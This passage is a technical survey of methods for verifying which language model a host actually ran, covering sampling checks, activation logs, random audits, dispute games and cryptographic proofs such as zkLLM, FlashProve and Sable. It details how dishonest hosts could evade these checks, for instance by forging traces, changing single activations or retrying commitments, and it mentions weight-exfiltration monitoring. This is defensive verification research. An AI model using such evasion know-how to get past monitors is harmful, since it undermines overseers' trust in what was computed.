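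*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving individual replies cryptographically, avoids that record by changing the sampling rule. The sampling noise comes from a secret key that the host has committed to, and the draft model uses the same noise as the large one. The host keeps a draft token only if the large model would have picked the same token with that noise. The draft model therefore affects the speed but not the text, so the host may generate with a smaller model first as long as every final token obeys the rule.

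### LOGIC's log-probabilities

For services that won't reveal their seeds, *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a check that doesn't need them. It was built for Inference.net, a network of up to 10,000 GPUs with many different owners. For each token, the host reports the most probable candidates and their log probabilities. With 20 candidates, this takes 25 to 31 bytes per token after compression, three to four times as much as a TOPLOC fingerprint.

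The verifier picks ten positions in the reply at random and recomputes the probabilities only at those positions. It keeps the candidates that appear in both its own list and the host's, pools their log-probabilities across the ten positions and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares the share of the host's log-probabilities below each value with the share of the verifier's, and finds the largest gap. If 60% of the host's log-probabilities are below −3 but only 40% of the verifier's are, the largest gap is at least 0.2. The test converts the largest gap into a p-value, and the verifier accepts the host if the p-value is at least 0.95.

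Singh tested the method with Llama 3.2 3B on two types of GPU. Honest hosts got p-values above 0.999, a host using 8-bit weights got about 0.15, and one using the 1-billion-parameter version got about 0.006. These p-values don't have their usual meaning. For two independent samples from the same distribution, the p-value would fall below 0.95 about 95% of the time. Honest hosts pass because their numbers are almost the same as the verifier's, so 0.95 is just a cut-off that worked in these tests.

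Singh also says that LOGIC catches a host that generates text with a cheaper model, because it samples positions from the reply as well as the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues list LOGIC among the methods that cannot verify sampling, and they are right about a host that runs the finished text through the agreed model and reports those probabilities, which pass the check. LOGIC catches only a host that reports the cheaper model's probabilities. TOPLOC also covers positions in the reply and has the same weakness. LOGIC is therefore an alternative to activation fingerprints, but not to a seeded check.

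### Changes to the input

A seeded check shows that the reply follows from a particular prompt, so the verifier has to know which prompt the customer sent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* routes all traffic to and from the host through a separate gateway. The gateway records every input, output and seed in a log that nobody can edit later, and blocks any output that has no matching input. This suits a developer worried about intruders on its own servers, but it does little for a customer who distrusts the developer, because the developer also runs the gateway.

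A gateway also records only what reaches it. If a router or another program changes the prompt earlier, the host honestly runs the model on the changed prompt and every check passes. To detect the change, the customer has to compare the recorded input with what they actually sent. On many services they cannot check the whole input, because it also contains the operator's confidential instructions. In Song's design, the operator commits to these instructions in advance and proves, without revealing them, that it used them.

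A host could also save money by reusing the reply and genuine log from an earlier, identical request. Song has the customer include a new random number of at least 128 bits in every request. The proof has to contain that number, so a proof from an earlier request will fail the check.

### Changes to the reply

To detect edits to the finished reply, the verifier must compare the text the customer received with the text that the logged tokens spell out. It also needs the tokens themselves, because different token sequences can often spell out the same text.

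Checking individual tokens can miss a reply that was cut short, because every remaining token is still correct. The end-token rule from *INTELLECT-2* helps catch this, as does a rule for lengths and stopping phrases that both sides agree on beforehand.

Many models also reason before they answer, and their developers often keep that reasoning hidden. A customer then can't replay the visible answer, because it depends on tokens they can't see. An auditor with access to the hidden tokens could replay it, or the host could prove the whole sequence without revealing the hidden tokens.

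Several proof systems explicitly cover the link between the logged computation and the reply. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the host proves that its token choices follow from logits it committed to, and that the final output matches those choices. *Seal, Then Sample* divides the computation into chunks and always proves the first, next to the input, and the last, next to the output. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it proves five of the 163 chunks, including those two.

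The connection between the reply and the logged computation can still be loose. At Song's default settings, the proof guarantees only that fewer than half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. This is enough to expose a host that replaces the whole model, but a host that changes one important word will usually go undetected. Song explicitly excludes such small edits from the guarantee. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work and would still not protect against a change to a single word.

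### Separate computation

None of these checks detects other work the machine does. A host can answer every request correctly and also copy the conversations, run other models or use the same prompt for its own purposes. Hohl's mobile agents had the same problem. Song therefore claims only that the host has a valid record of the computation, not that particular hardware performed it at a particular time. The log contains only the runs that the host chose to record, so detecting extra work requires evidence about the whole machine, such as the batch sizes that Cankaya infers from rounding errors.

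## Committing to the whole record and opening a few entries

The host can keep a complete log, covering every layer, on its own machine, whereas a fingerprint discards most of the log. The host sends the verifier only a commitment to the log, such as the 32-byte root of a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks a few entries at random, the host opens them, and the verifier checks the arithmetic there without replaying the whole run.

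The host must commit to the whole record before it learns which entries the verifier will check, as in an audit of whole runs. Otherwise, it could invent all the other entries.

The random choice also has to come from the verifier. Many cryptographic protocols avoid the extra exchange of messages by computing the "random" choice from the commitment itself, but this is risky when each check has a fair chance of missing a change. If a check catches a certain change half the time, the host could alter an unimportant number in its log to get a new commitment and a new choice of places, and repeat this until the check misses the change. This would take two attempts on average. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the exchange of messages, and the paper describes a secure version without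 it as an open problem.

### Random paths through a model

The protocol starts with a commitment to the model's weights, which someone trustworthy publishes at the end of training. For each request, the host runs the model, builds a Merkle tree over all the activations and sends the root with the output. The verifier replies with a random string, which selects one number in the output layer, then one of the numbers that fed into it, and so on back to the input.

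At each stop on this path, the host opens the selected activation $a_j$, the activations $a_i$ that feed into it and the weights $w_{ij}$ that connect them. The verifier checks that

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the incoming activations are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A log that gives 0.9 at this position fails the check.

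Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single activations scattered across the model. They found that different models often have nearly the same activations in early layers, so a check there would usually pass even if the host ran a different model. A path crosses every layer and ends at the input, which the host cannot change because the verifier already knows it.

### The assumption about traces

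The protocol assumes that if two models give substantially different outputs for the same input, their activations also differ substantially. Anchuri and colleagues call this trace separation. Suppose trace separation fails for at most 1% of requests, and a random path misses such a difference at most 2% of the time. Then a host that runs another model and logs that model's activations passes the check with probability at most 3%.

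Nobody has proved that neural networks have this property, so the researchers tested for it experimentally. They passed the substitute model's activations through the agreed model's weights and measured how far the results were from the agreed model's own values. A distance of 0 would mean the two models were indistinguishable at that point.

The first experiments used ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. One copy told dogs from cats and another told dogs from squirrels. For each of 3,522 dog pictures that both copies classified correctly, the researchers followed 50 random paths. The average difference along a path was never below 0.070. Two copies trained for the same task, with the same cat pictures but different dog pictures, differed by at least 0.081.

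The next comparison was between the chat version of Llama 2 7B and the base model that Meta made it from. Their weights differ by only about 5%. On 25 short texts, the average difference in their intermediate values was about 0.013 in the first of the 32 blocks of layers and 0.267 in the last.

These results support the assumption for the models tested, but they don't account for rounding differences between honest hosts. Anchuri and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0.0001 for a small test network. However, they ran Llama in FP16, where numbers near 1 are about 0.001 apart, so a single rounding difference could exceed that tolerance. The verifier would need a looser tolerance, but Anchuri and colleagues did not measure how loose it should be. They also leave quantized models to future work.

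If the assumption fails for some pair of models, the 3% limit in the example no longer holds. A host could then run the wrong model, log that model's activations honestly and still pass most checks. The assumption also offers no protection when two models give similar outputs, because it applies only to requests where their outputs clearly differ.

### Forged traces

A host could also run a model that needs less compute for the reply and then invent a log that satisfies the agreed model's equations. No theorem covers this case, so Anchuri and colleagues tried several attacks. In one, they searched for an input that would make Llama 2 7B produce a desired output, and used the activations from that input as the forged log. Over about 3.5 million paths, the difference from the genuine activations never fell below 0.373. In another, they swapped the scores of the most and least probable tokens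 and adjusted the activations near the start of the model to match. The smallest difference was 0.031.

An attack on a network with only three layers worked backwards from the output. It never passed at every layer with a tolerance of 0.001, but it succeeded in about 12% of cases at 0.01 and 73% at 0.1.

The forgery experiments are weaker evidence than they appear. They measure the distance between the forged activations and the genuine ones, but the verifier does not have the genuine ones. It checks only whether each opened activation follows from its inputs. If a host changes some activations in one layer and computes all later layers correctly from them, the later activations may be far from the genuine ones but will still pass every check. The verifier detects the change only if it checks one of the activations the host changed.

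A careful host would therefore change as few numbers as possible. Anchuri and colleagues point out that if the host changes one activation in a layer of *N*, a random path has a 1/*N* chance of going through it. Llama 2 7B has layers with 4,096 activations, so the verifier would have about a 0.02% chance of catching the change. Checking more paths raises that chance only in proportion to the share of the layer they cover. To have a 95% chance, the verifier would need to check about 95% of the layer, which is almost as much work as checking everything.

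Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol does not protect language models against a host that can log any values it chooses. The protocol suits customers who fear that a host has replaced the entire model, because a replacement changes numbers throughout the log in every run. Random checks over repeated requests then make the host more likely to be caught.

### The cost of a path

The protocol's main advantage is speed. For Llama 2 7B and a text of 64 tokens, committing to the log added 5.8 milliseconds to the time needed to run the model on a consumer graphics card. On the same machine, zkLLM, which proves the whole computation cryptographically, took 388 seconds. Verification took about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM.

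The host sends more data, however. The log consists of 192 arrays, each with 4,096 numbers for every token. For one path, the host opens one token's numbers in each array:

$$192 \times 4{,}096 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 3.1 \text{ megabytes}$$

Compression halves this, and the weights and Merkle openings bring the total to about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for a zkLLM proof. The host must also keep the full log until the verifier chooses a path. At four bytes per number, the log for 64 tokens takes up about 200 megabytes.

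Opening entries reveals actual weights and activations to the verifier, so a developer with a secret model would expose a little more of it with every audit. Anchuri and colleagues suggest using cryptography to prove the few equations on the path without revealing the numbers, but they have not built this.

### TensorCommitments

TensorCommitments, a method by Baser and colleagues, also has the host commit to activations from throughout the model and open a few later. As in TOPLOC, the host finds a polynomial that passes through the activations instead of hashing them. It then sends only the polynomial's value at a secret point, encoded in 48 bytes, rather than the coefficients.

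A small example shows how the host can open an entry without revealing the rest. Suppose the polynomial is $f(x) = x^2 + 1$, the secret point is 10, and the host wants to show that $f(2) = 5$. If that is true, $f(x) - 5$ must be divisible by $x - 2$, and it is:

$$x^2 - 4 = (x-2)(x+2)$$

At the secret point, the left side is 96 and the right side is 8 × 12, also 96. The host sends an encoded form of the 12, and the verifier can check the multiplication on the encoded numbers. If the host claimed that $f(2) = 6$, it would need a number that gives 95 when multiplied by 8, which it cannot work out without knowing the secret point.

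The secret point must stay hidden from both parties. A trusted setup generates it, publishes the encoded values that the host needs and then destroys the point. Anyone who kept a copy could open any entry to any value. Several organisations can run the setup together to reduce this risk.

A valid opening proves that a number is in the log, but the log could come from another model. The verifier therefore also opens the inputs that the model should have used to compute that number, recomputes it with its own copy of the weights, and accepts the entry if the two values differ only slightly. For an attention step, the inputs include numbers from other tokens. The verifier can do this without a GPU, but it needs the weights of the layers it checks.

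As with the other methods, the verifier also has to compare the logged input with the prompt that the customer sent.

With Llama 2 13B, a run of 512 tokens took about 10.2 seconds on an A100. The host spent another 98.6 milliseconds on the commitment and openings, and the verifier took about 12 milliseconds. The commitment and the data that tie the openings to it came to 880 bytes, not counting the numbers the verifier needs to recompute entries.

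### Choosing which layers to check

Suppose the verifier selects an altered layer with probability $p$ and checks $k$ entries in it. If a fraction $\rho$ of the layer's entries are wrong by more than the tolerance, the chance of catching the host is at least

$$p\,\big[1-(1-\rho)^k\big]$$

With $p$ = 0.5, $k$ = 20 and a tenth of the entries wrong, the chance of detection is about 44%. If only one entry in 4,096 is wrong, it is about 0.24%. The polynomials make the openings shorter, but small changes are as hard to find as they are with random paths.

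Baser and colleagues try to raise $p$ for the layers that matter most. They use statistics of each layer's weights to estimate how much a disturbance there would affect the output, and concentrate the checks on the highest-ranking layers. A host that knows the ranking can tamper with other layers, so the verifier can use the ranking some of the time and otherwise choose layers at random after the host has committed.

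They tested this against a simulated host that knew the policy but not the particular choice:

| How often the verifier uses the ranking | Changes missed | Changes missed that also altered the output |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| Half the time | 35.1% | 5.4% |
| Always | 100% | 4.0% |

Some random choice of layers is necessary against a malicious host, even though using the ranking every time gives the best average in the last column. A host can see what its change does to the output before it commits. If the verifier always checks the same layers, the host can try changes in the other layers until one has an effect, which would take about 25 attempts at a rate of 4%, and no check will ever expose that change.

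### Attacks and detection rates

Baser and colleagues designed the altered prompts and noisy weights in their tests to get past a fingerprint of the final layer. They looked for prompt edits, such as an added negation, that changed the meaning of the reply but hardly affected the largest final activations. They could also copy those activations from an honest run into the altered one. For the weights, they scaled the noise to keep its effect on the final activations small. Their method improved median detection over TOPLOC by 48% for the altered prompts and 12% for the noise.

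They also simulated hosts that want to save money. One replaced weight matrices with simpler approximations that need fewer multiplications, one skipped blocks of layers, and one computed in 4-bit precision while claiming to use 16 bits.

| Alteration | Detected by TOPLOC | Detected by TensorCommitments |
|---|---|---|
| Approximated weight matrices | 73% | 92% |
| Skipped blocks | 97% | 99% |
| 4-bit precision presented as 16-bit | 62% | 90% |

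Skipping blocks changes the final activations so much that both methods detect it. Approximations change the final activations less, and recomputing entries inside the altered layers detects them better. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because TOPLOC ran with its fixed limits instead of limits calibrated for each model. Baser and colleagues also give no false-alarm rate for these figures, so a customer cannot judge from the percentages alone how the method would perform in practice.

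### Settling a dispute between two hosts

Random checks often miss a single wrong number, but a second host that runs the same request can help find it every time. If both hosts return the same result, the customer accepts it. If the results differ, the hosts' logs must diverge somewhere, and a referee only has to find the first difference and recompute that step.

In 2013 Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed using repeated halving to find the first step where the hosts' results differ, and Anchuri and colleagues describe a version for neural networks. Each host commits to a log whose entries each contain one step's result and a hash of all earlier results, so if the hosts' entries for some step match, all their earlier results match too.

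Suppose a run has 1,024 steps, the hosts start from the same input, and one of them makes a change at step 700. The referee compares the entries halfway through the disputed stretch, and keeps the half in which the logs go from matching to differing:

| Round | Step compared | Entries | First difference lies in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | match | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | differ | 513–768 |
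| 3 | 640 | match | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | differ | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | match | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | match | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | match | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | differ | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | match | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | match | 700 |

After ten rounds, the referee knows that the hosts agree on everything up to step 699 and disagree about step 700. It opens the inputs to step 700, which both hosts agree on, recomputes the step, and rejects the host whose result is wrong. A run with a million steps would need 20 rounds.

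Verde, the system of Arun and colleagues, follows the same principle but takes fewer rounds than halving the range of steps each time. Hashes are so short that each host can send dozens of them at once. In the example, each host could first send the hashes for every 32nd step. They would match at step 672 and differ at step 704. The hosts would then send the 32 hashes for steps 673 to 704, and the referee would find step 700 in the second round.

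Verde was designed mainly for training but also applies to inference. It searches a run in two phases. In training, the first phase finds the training step at which the hosts diverged. The second finds the first operator within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, that the hosts recorded differently. For each operator, a host records the operation and the hashes of all its inputs and outputs.

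The referee can often settle a dispute without recomputing anything. If the hosts disagree about which operation comes next, it checks the agreed architecture. If they disagree about a weight, it asks each host for a Merkle opening against the commitment to the original weights, which only the host with the right weight can provide. A host that edited one weight therefore loses as soon as the edit causes a dispute. The referee recomputes the operator only if the inputs match and the outputs differ. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model, so the customer could be the referee.

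### At least one honest host

The guarantee holds only if at least one host is honest. If two hosts collude and return the same false reply, no dispute arises. If they return different false replies, the referee exposes one host and accepts the other's false reply. Arun and colleagues therefore want a large pool of hosts that are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault. Hosts that rent machines in the same data centre, for example, might suffer the same fault.

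Honest hosts must also get identical results down to the last bit, which is why Verde needs reproducible operators.

Running every request twice at least doubles the computation. A customer could send only a random sample of requests to a second host, but would then miss any tampering with the rest. Both hosts also need the weights. That works for an open-weight model, but a developer who keeps the weights secret would be unlikely to give them to an independent company. If the developer ran both hosts, the customer would have no reason to assume that one of them was honest.

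### Who writes the log

In all of these schemes, the host's own software writes the log, so the host still decides which runs to record.

An independent device, such as a network tap, could record what the host actually sends and receives. A network tap attaches to a cable and copies the data passing through it. A 2026 design hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, uses these taps for verification between parties that don't trust each other.

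A tap between the host and its customers would prevent the host from leaving a request out of the record, changing its time or claiming to have sent a different reply. If a model runs on several machines, some activations also travel between them over cables, so a tap there could record them without relying on the host's software. The tap could keep only a hash of each message, and the host would later have to produce messages that match the hashes. A verifier could then pick some of these messages at random and replay the runs they belong to.

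The verifier would need to know that the host has not tampered with the taps, and the host would need to know that the taps do not leak customers' conversations or the model's weights. The taps must also cover every connection, because the host could send hidden traffic over an unmonitored cable or a wireless link. Someone would have to inspect the building repeatedly.

Encryption causes another problem, because the tap then records data that nobody can interpret without the keys. The host would have to commit to the keys beforehand and reveal those for the messages that the verifier selects. Without the commitment, the host could choose keys that decrypt the recorded data into something harmless.

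A tap also cannot record what happens inside a chip. If a model fits on one machine, the tap records only prompts and replies, and the verifier still needs the reference and a replay to judge whether the right model produced those replies from those prompts. The host could also use spare capacity for secret work, and a tap would record the results only if they left the machine.

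## Cryptographic proofs of the computation

A verifier who opens a few random entries of a log will usually miss a single wrong number, and will see some of the weights. A cryptographic proof of inference can avoid both problems. The verifier checks random combinations of all the numbers, which makes one wrong entry about as easy to detect as a thousand wrong entries.

### Checking a product without repeating it

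Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that checks a matrix product with far less work than computing it takes.

Suppose a verifier asks a host to multiply

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The host returns $C$, which has one wrong entry:

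$$AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and stacks them in a column $r$. Multiplying $B$ by $r$ gives (45, 61), and multiplying $A$ by the result gives (167, 379). The verifier also multiplies the host's $C$ by $r$ and gets (167, 384). The second entries differ, so $C$ is wrong.

The difference of 5 is the host's error (1) multiplied by the second random number (5). The test would have missed the error only if that random number had been 0. If the verifier draws from a million possible numbers, a wrong product has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing, however large the matrices are.

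The verifier tests whether a matrix product is correct without multiplying the two matrices together. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the test takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product by the usual method takes about 69 billion.

The test needs exact arithmetic, because in floating point the two calculations would round differently and an honest host would fail it. So proof systems usually replace the model's numbers with whole numbers and calculate modulo a large prime, as TOPLOC does for its fingerprints.

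### Sumcheck and SafetyNets

Freivalds' test still requires the verifier to have both matrices and their product, which in a language model means the weights and every activation. Sumcheck, a method that Carsten Lund and three colleagues published in 1992, shifts most of the verifier's work to the host.

The verifier again mixes rows and columns at random. In the example, it might take −1 times the first row of $A$ plus 2 times the second, which gives (5, 6), and −2 times the first column of $B$ plus 3 times the second, which gives (8, 10). Mixing the correct product in the same way gives 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100, but mixing the host's $C$ gives 106, so the host now has to justify 106 as the sum of two terms.

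In a real layer the sum has thousands of terms, and the verifier does not want to compute them. It asks the host for a formula that gives the first term at $x=0$ and the second at $x=1$. The honest formula is

$$g(x) = (5+x)(8+2x) = 40 + 18x + 2x^2$$

because $5+x$ goes from 5 to 6 and $8+2x$ goes from 8 to 10. Its values, 40 and 60, add up to 100. A host defending 106 has to send a different formula, such as $43+18x+2x^2$, whose values are 43 and 63.

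The verifier then picks a random $x$, say 4. The false formula gives 147, but the two factors are 9 and 16, whose product is 144. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two values of $x$. If the verifier chooses from two billion values, a false formula passes this check about one time in a billion.

To finish the check, the verifier needs only 9, a mixture of all the entries in $A$, and 16, a mixture of all the entries in $B$. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds.

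In a neural network, one of the two matrices holds weights and the other holds activations from the previous layer. A claim about a mixture of those activations is also a claim about the previous layer's output, so the host and the verifier repeat the procedure there. They work backwards to the input, which the verifier knows. This leaves the verifier with one mixture of the weights to check for each layer.

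SafetyNets (Zahra Ghodsi, Tianyu Gu and Siddharth Garg, 2017) applied this approach to three- and four-layer neural networks that recognised handwritten digits and speech sounds. Sumcheck handles only addition and multiplication, so the networks squared every number instead of setting negative numbers to zero, the usual step. The customer still needed the weights to work out the last mixtures.

Newer systems handle other functions with lookup tables. The host lists every input and output it used for a function and proves that each pair is in a public table. One way to do this gives each pair a number and compares two sums at a random point $Z$. If the host looked up entries 2, 2 and 3, it shows that

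$$\frac{1}{Z-2}+\frac{1}{Z-2}+\frac{1}{Z-3} = \frac{2}{Z-2}+\frac{1}{Z-3}$$

The right side may contain only entries from the table, each with a count of how often the host used it. If the host used a pair numbered 7 that is not in the table, the left side contains the term $1/(Z-7)$, and no choice of counts can make the two sides equal except by a rare coincidence.

### Tying the proof to committed weights

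A verifier without the weights has to get the final mixtures from the host, which could invent them. The host therefore commits to the weights in advance and proves that each mixture comes from the committed data.

With only an ordinary Merkle tree, the verifier would have to open every weight to check a mixture of all of them. Many systems extend the data with a Reed–Solomon code before building the tree. Suppose the host has 4,096 numbers. They determine a polynomial, and the host builds the Merkle tree over the polynomial's values at 8,192 points. Changing even one of the original numbers gives a different polynomial, which can agree with the old one at no more than 4,095 points, so more than half of the values change.

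A random check now has a more than 50% chance of finding one changed number, up from 0.02%, and a hundred such checks would miss it about once in 10³⁰ attempts. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that uses this kind of code. The host repeatedly folds the list in half with random multipliers until it reaches the claimed mixture, and the verifier checks at random places that each shorter list follows from the one before.

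In Solberg's system, the host can replace the verifier's live questions with "random" choices computed from a hash of everything it has sent so far. This is risky with the random paths of Anchuri and colleagues, because a host could retry until the checks missed an error. Retrying is hopeless against Solberg's system, where a false statement has about a one in 10³¹ chance of passing. The resulting proof is a file that anyone can check later.

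The mixtures still leak information. If the host revealed four different mixtures of a matrix with four entries, the verifier could usually solve for every entry. To prevent this, the host can add random numbers to the data before committing and mask its later messages. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

### From zkLLM to FlashProve

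Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM in 2024. It combined sumcheck with lookup tables and a special method for attention. According to Solberg, it could prove one run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. In the test by Anchuri and colleagues, zkLLM needed about six seconds per token for Llama 2 7B.

In early November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which can prove about 110 tokens per second for a model about 30 times as large as the largest one zkLLM handled. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* credits Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters. Each token uses only about 17 billion of those parameters,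 which reduces the work. FlashProve supports only mixture-of-experts models.

The researchers started from a version of Maverick that someone else had quantized to 4 bits, and converted its computation to whole numbers and lookup tables. The host feeds the weights through the GPU in pieces, so it needs only one H100 and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

Before serving any requests, the host takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights. The customer downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment once, then an 18.78-megabyte proof for each request of 1,024 tokens. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and doesn't require a GPU. A TOPLOC fingerprint of the same text would be only about 8 kilobytes, but the verifier would need the weights and a GPU.

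The host has to make a new commitment after about 16 million requests, because the masking that hides the weights protects only a limited number of openings. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches, and each batch in the main benchmark had 24 requests. At about 110 tokens per second, proving a batch of that size takes nearly four minutes, so a proof would usually arrive well after the reply.

### The overhead

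Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM running Maverick in an 8-bit format on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long across runs and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison covers prompt processing, which is much faster than generating text. If generating a text takes four times as long as processing it as a prompt, proving it would take roughly 18 to 24 times as long as generating it.

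Proving every reply would still take too much computation for a busy service. But a host could commit to all its replies and prove only those that the verifier picks at random. Proving 1% of requests would add less than one prefill pass per request on average. As with other random audits, though, a host that altered one customer's replies would probably escape detection.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), citing Anthropic's technical paper, reports that an earlier system, VerInf, was slower, taking 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. Attestable's system is harder to compare because the company reports its speed, 53 to 77 tokens per second, for a different model and has not published its code.

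### Which parts a computer has checked

A proof system needs three properties. Completeness means that an honest host can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that a dishonest host cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. The FlashProve team proved all three for its protocol in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

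These results cover the protocol and a slow verifier, also written in Lean, which accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. Customers would normally use a faster verifier in C++. It gave the same result as the Lean version on every test proof, but nobody has proved that it always will. According to Help Net Security, the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and someone has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express the paper's intended claims.

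No part of the host's program has been formally verified. This matters more for secrecy than for soundness, which holds whatever program the host runs. A programming mistake in the masking could expose the weights without making any proof fail. The time a proof takes could also leak information about the weights, but Anthropic left that risk out of scope for this version.

### What a valid proof asserts

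The statement behind a proof of inference has the form

$$y = F(W, x, r), \qquad \text{where } W \text{ matches the published commitment}$$

Here $F$ is the exact function that the host agreed to compute, $W$ the weights, $x$ the input, $r$ the random seed if there is one, and $y$ the output. A valid proof establishes this equation. How useful the proof is to the customer depends on what each symbol stands for in a particular system.

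In FlashProve's default setting, $y$ is a single token. The proof shows that, given a window of up to 1,024 tokens, the committed model gives its highest score to a particular next token. It takes the tokens before that one as given, including any earlier part of the reply. If someone changed a word in those earlier tokens, the proof would still pass, because the changed word is part of $x$.

The host can also have FlashProve check every token of a reply. Ticong reports no measurable difference in speed, which makes sense because the proof already covers the model's computation for the whole window. Even when it checks every token, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. Solberg notes that a reply the host cut short also passes the check as a shorter reply.

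The host's commitment to the weights does not identify the model. A customer who gets the commitment only from the host knows that every reply came from the same weights, but those could be the weights of a cheaper model. Someone the customer trusts, such as an evaluator who tested the model, has to confirm which weights the commitment is for. The host's proofs would fail if even one weight were changed after the commitment, but any earlier change would be part of the committed model.

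FlashProve also reveals the model's architecture, but not its weights. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's hope that such proofs could help with "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". However, Anthropic has not announced any use of FlashProve in its own services, and the repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact.

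### The proved model and the served model

The biggest practical problem is a mismatch in $F$. Hosts normally serve models in floating point, but FlashProve proves a separate whole-number version. On two sets of Wikipedia text, that version's top choice for the next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions.

Small differences like these add up over a reply. If each token independently had a 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than one time in a thousand. Models predict their own text better than Wikipedia, so the real chance of a match may be higher, but Anthropic's test with real replies gave a similar result. The researchers used the whole-number model to score 192 replies that a conventional floating-point system had generated. According to Ticong, none matched that model's top choice at every position.

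An honest host that serves the normal model could therefore prove almost no complete replies under the exact rule. FlashProve offers a looser rule that accepts tokens close to the top choice. But a cheaper model also produces many such tokens, so the rule's value depends on how strict its limits are. Passing it does not establish how the host generated the text.

Song also objects that if honest hosts sometimes fail to produce a proof, a customer who sends enough requests could learn something about the model's hidden activations from the pattern of failures. Each failure depends on those activations, so this could happen even though every proof is zero-knowledge.

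### Serving the exact model

Solberg's system, Sable, removes the mismatch by having the host serve the whole-number model itself. The model's definition fixes every rounding step, including those in the softmax and in token selection. The proof covers every token of the reply, the stopping rule and the random draw, whose seed depends partly on a random number from the customer.

Sable does its arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, which is small enough for fast arithmetic on a GPU. However, a wrong result can pass the check if it differs from the right one by a multiple of the prime. Modulo 11, for example, 3 × 4 equals 1, so a host could claim that the product is 1 and still pass. Sable prevents this by limiting the size of every number. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers reaches at most about 530 million, well below the prime, so a calculation that is right modulo the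 prime is also right for ordinary whole numbers. Lookup counts have the same problem. A text of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, so a host could look up an invalid entry exactly as many times as the prime, which would make its count zero modulo the prime. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of about a billion, too few for any count to reach the prime.

The two systems make different trade-offs:

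| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion per token | 32 billion parameters, all used for every token |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| GPU | H100 | RTX PRO 6000 |
| Proof size | 18.8 megabytes | About 110 to 500 megabytes |
| Checking time on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
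| Part of the reply covered | One token by default | Every token, sampling and stopping |

Sable proved Qwen2.5-32B's computation on a text of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's own serving software, and up to 50 times as long in other tests. Per parameter and token, zkLLM took 40 to 64 times as long as Sable.

When serving one request at a time, the whole-number model generated 27.5 tokens per second, slightly more than an 8-bit floating-point version of the same model and 30% more than the 16-bit version. With 32 requests at once, it generated tokens at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process long prompts.

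The whole-number models lost some accuracy. For Qwen2.5-32B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 8.3%, compared with 0.7% for ordinary 8-bit quantization. On two Qwen3 models, scores fell by 1.4 to 1.6 points on a general-knowledge exam and by 1.4 to 1.7 points on school maths problems. Part of the effect was a change in style. The whole-number version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 maths answers in a chatty step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the 16-bit version. Customers might well notice this, so a host would have to describe the whole-number model as a separate product.

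An unusual input could also take the calculation outside the ranges Sable allows, and the host could not then prove it. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences of 4,096 tokens meant to cause the problem. Someone who knows the weights could still search for such an input.

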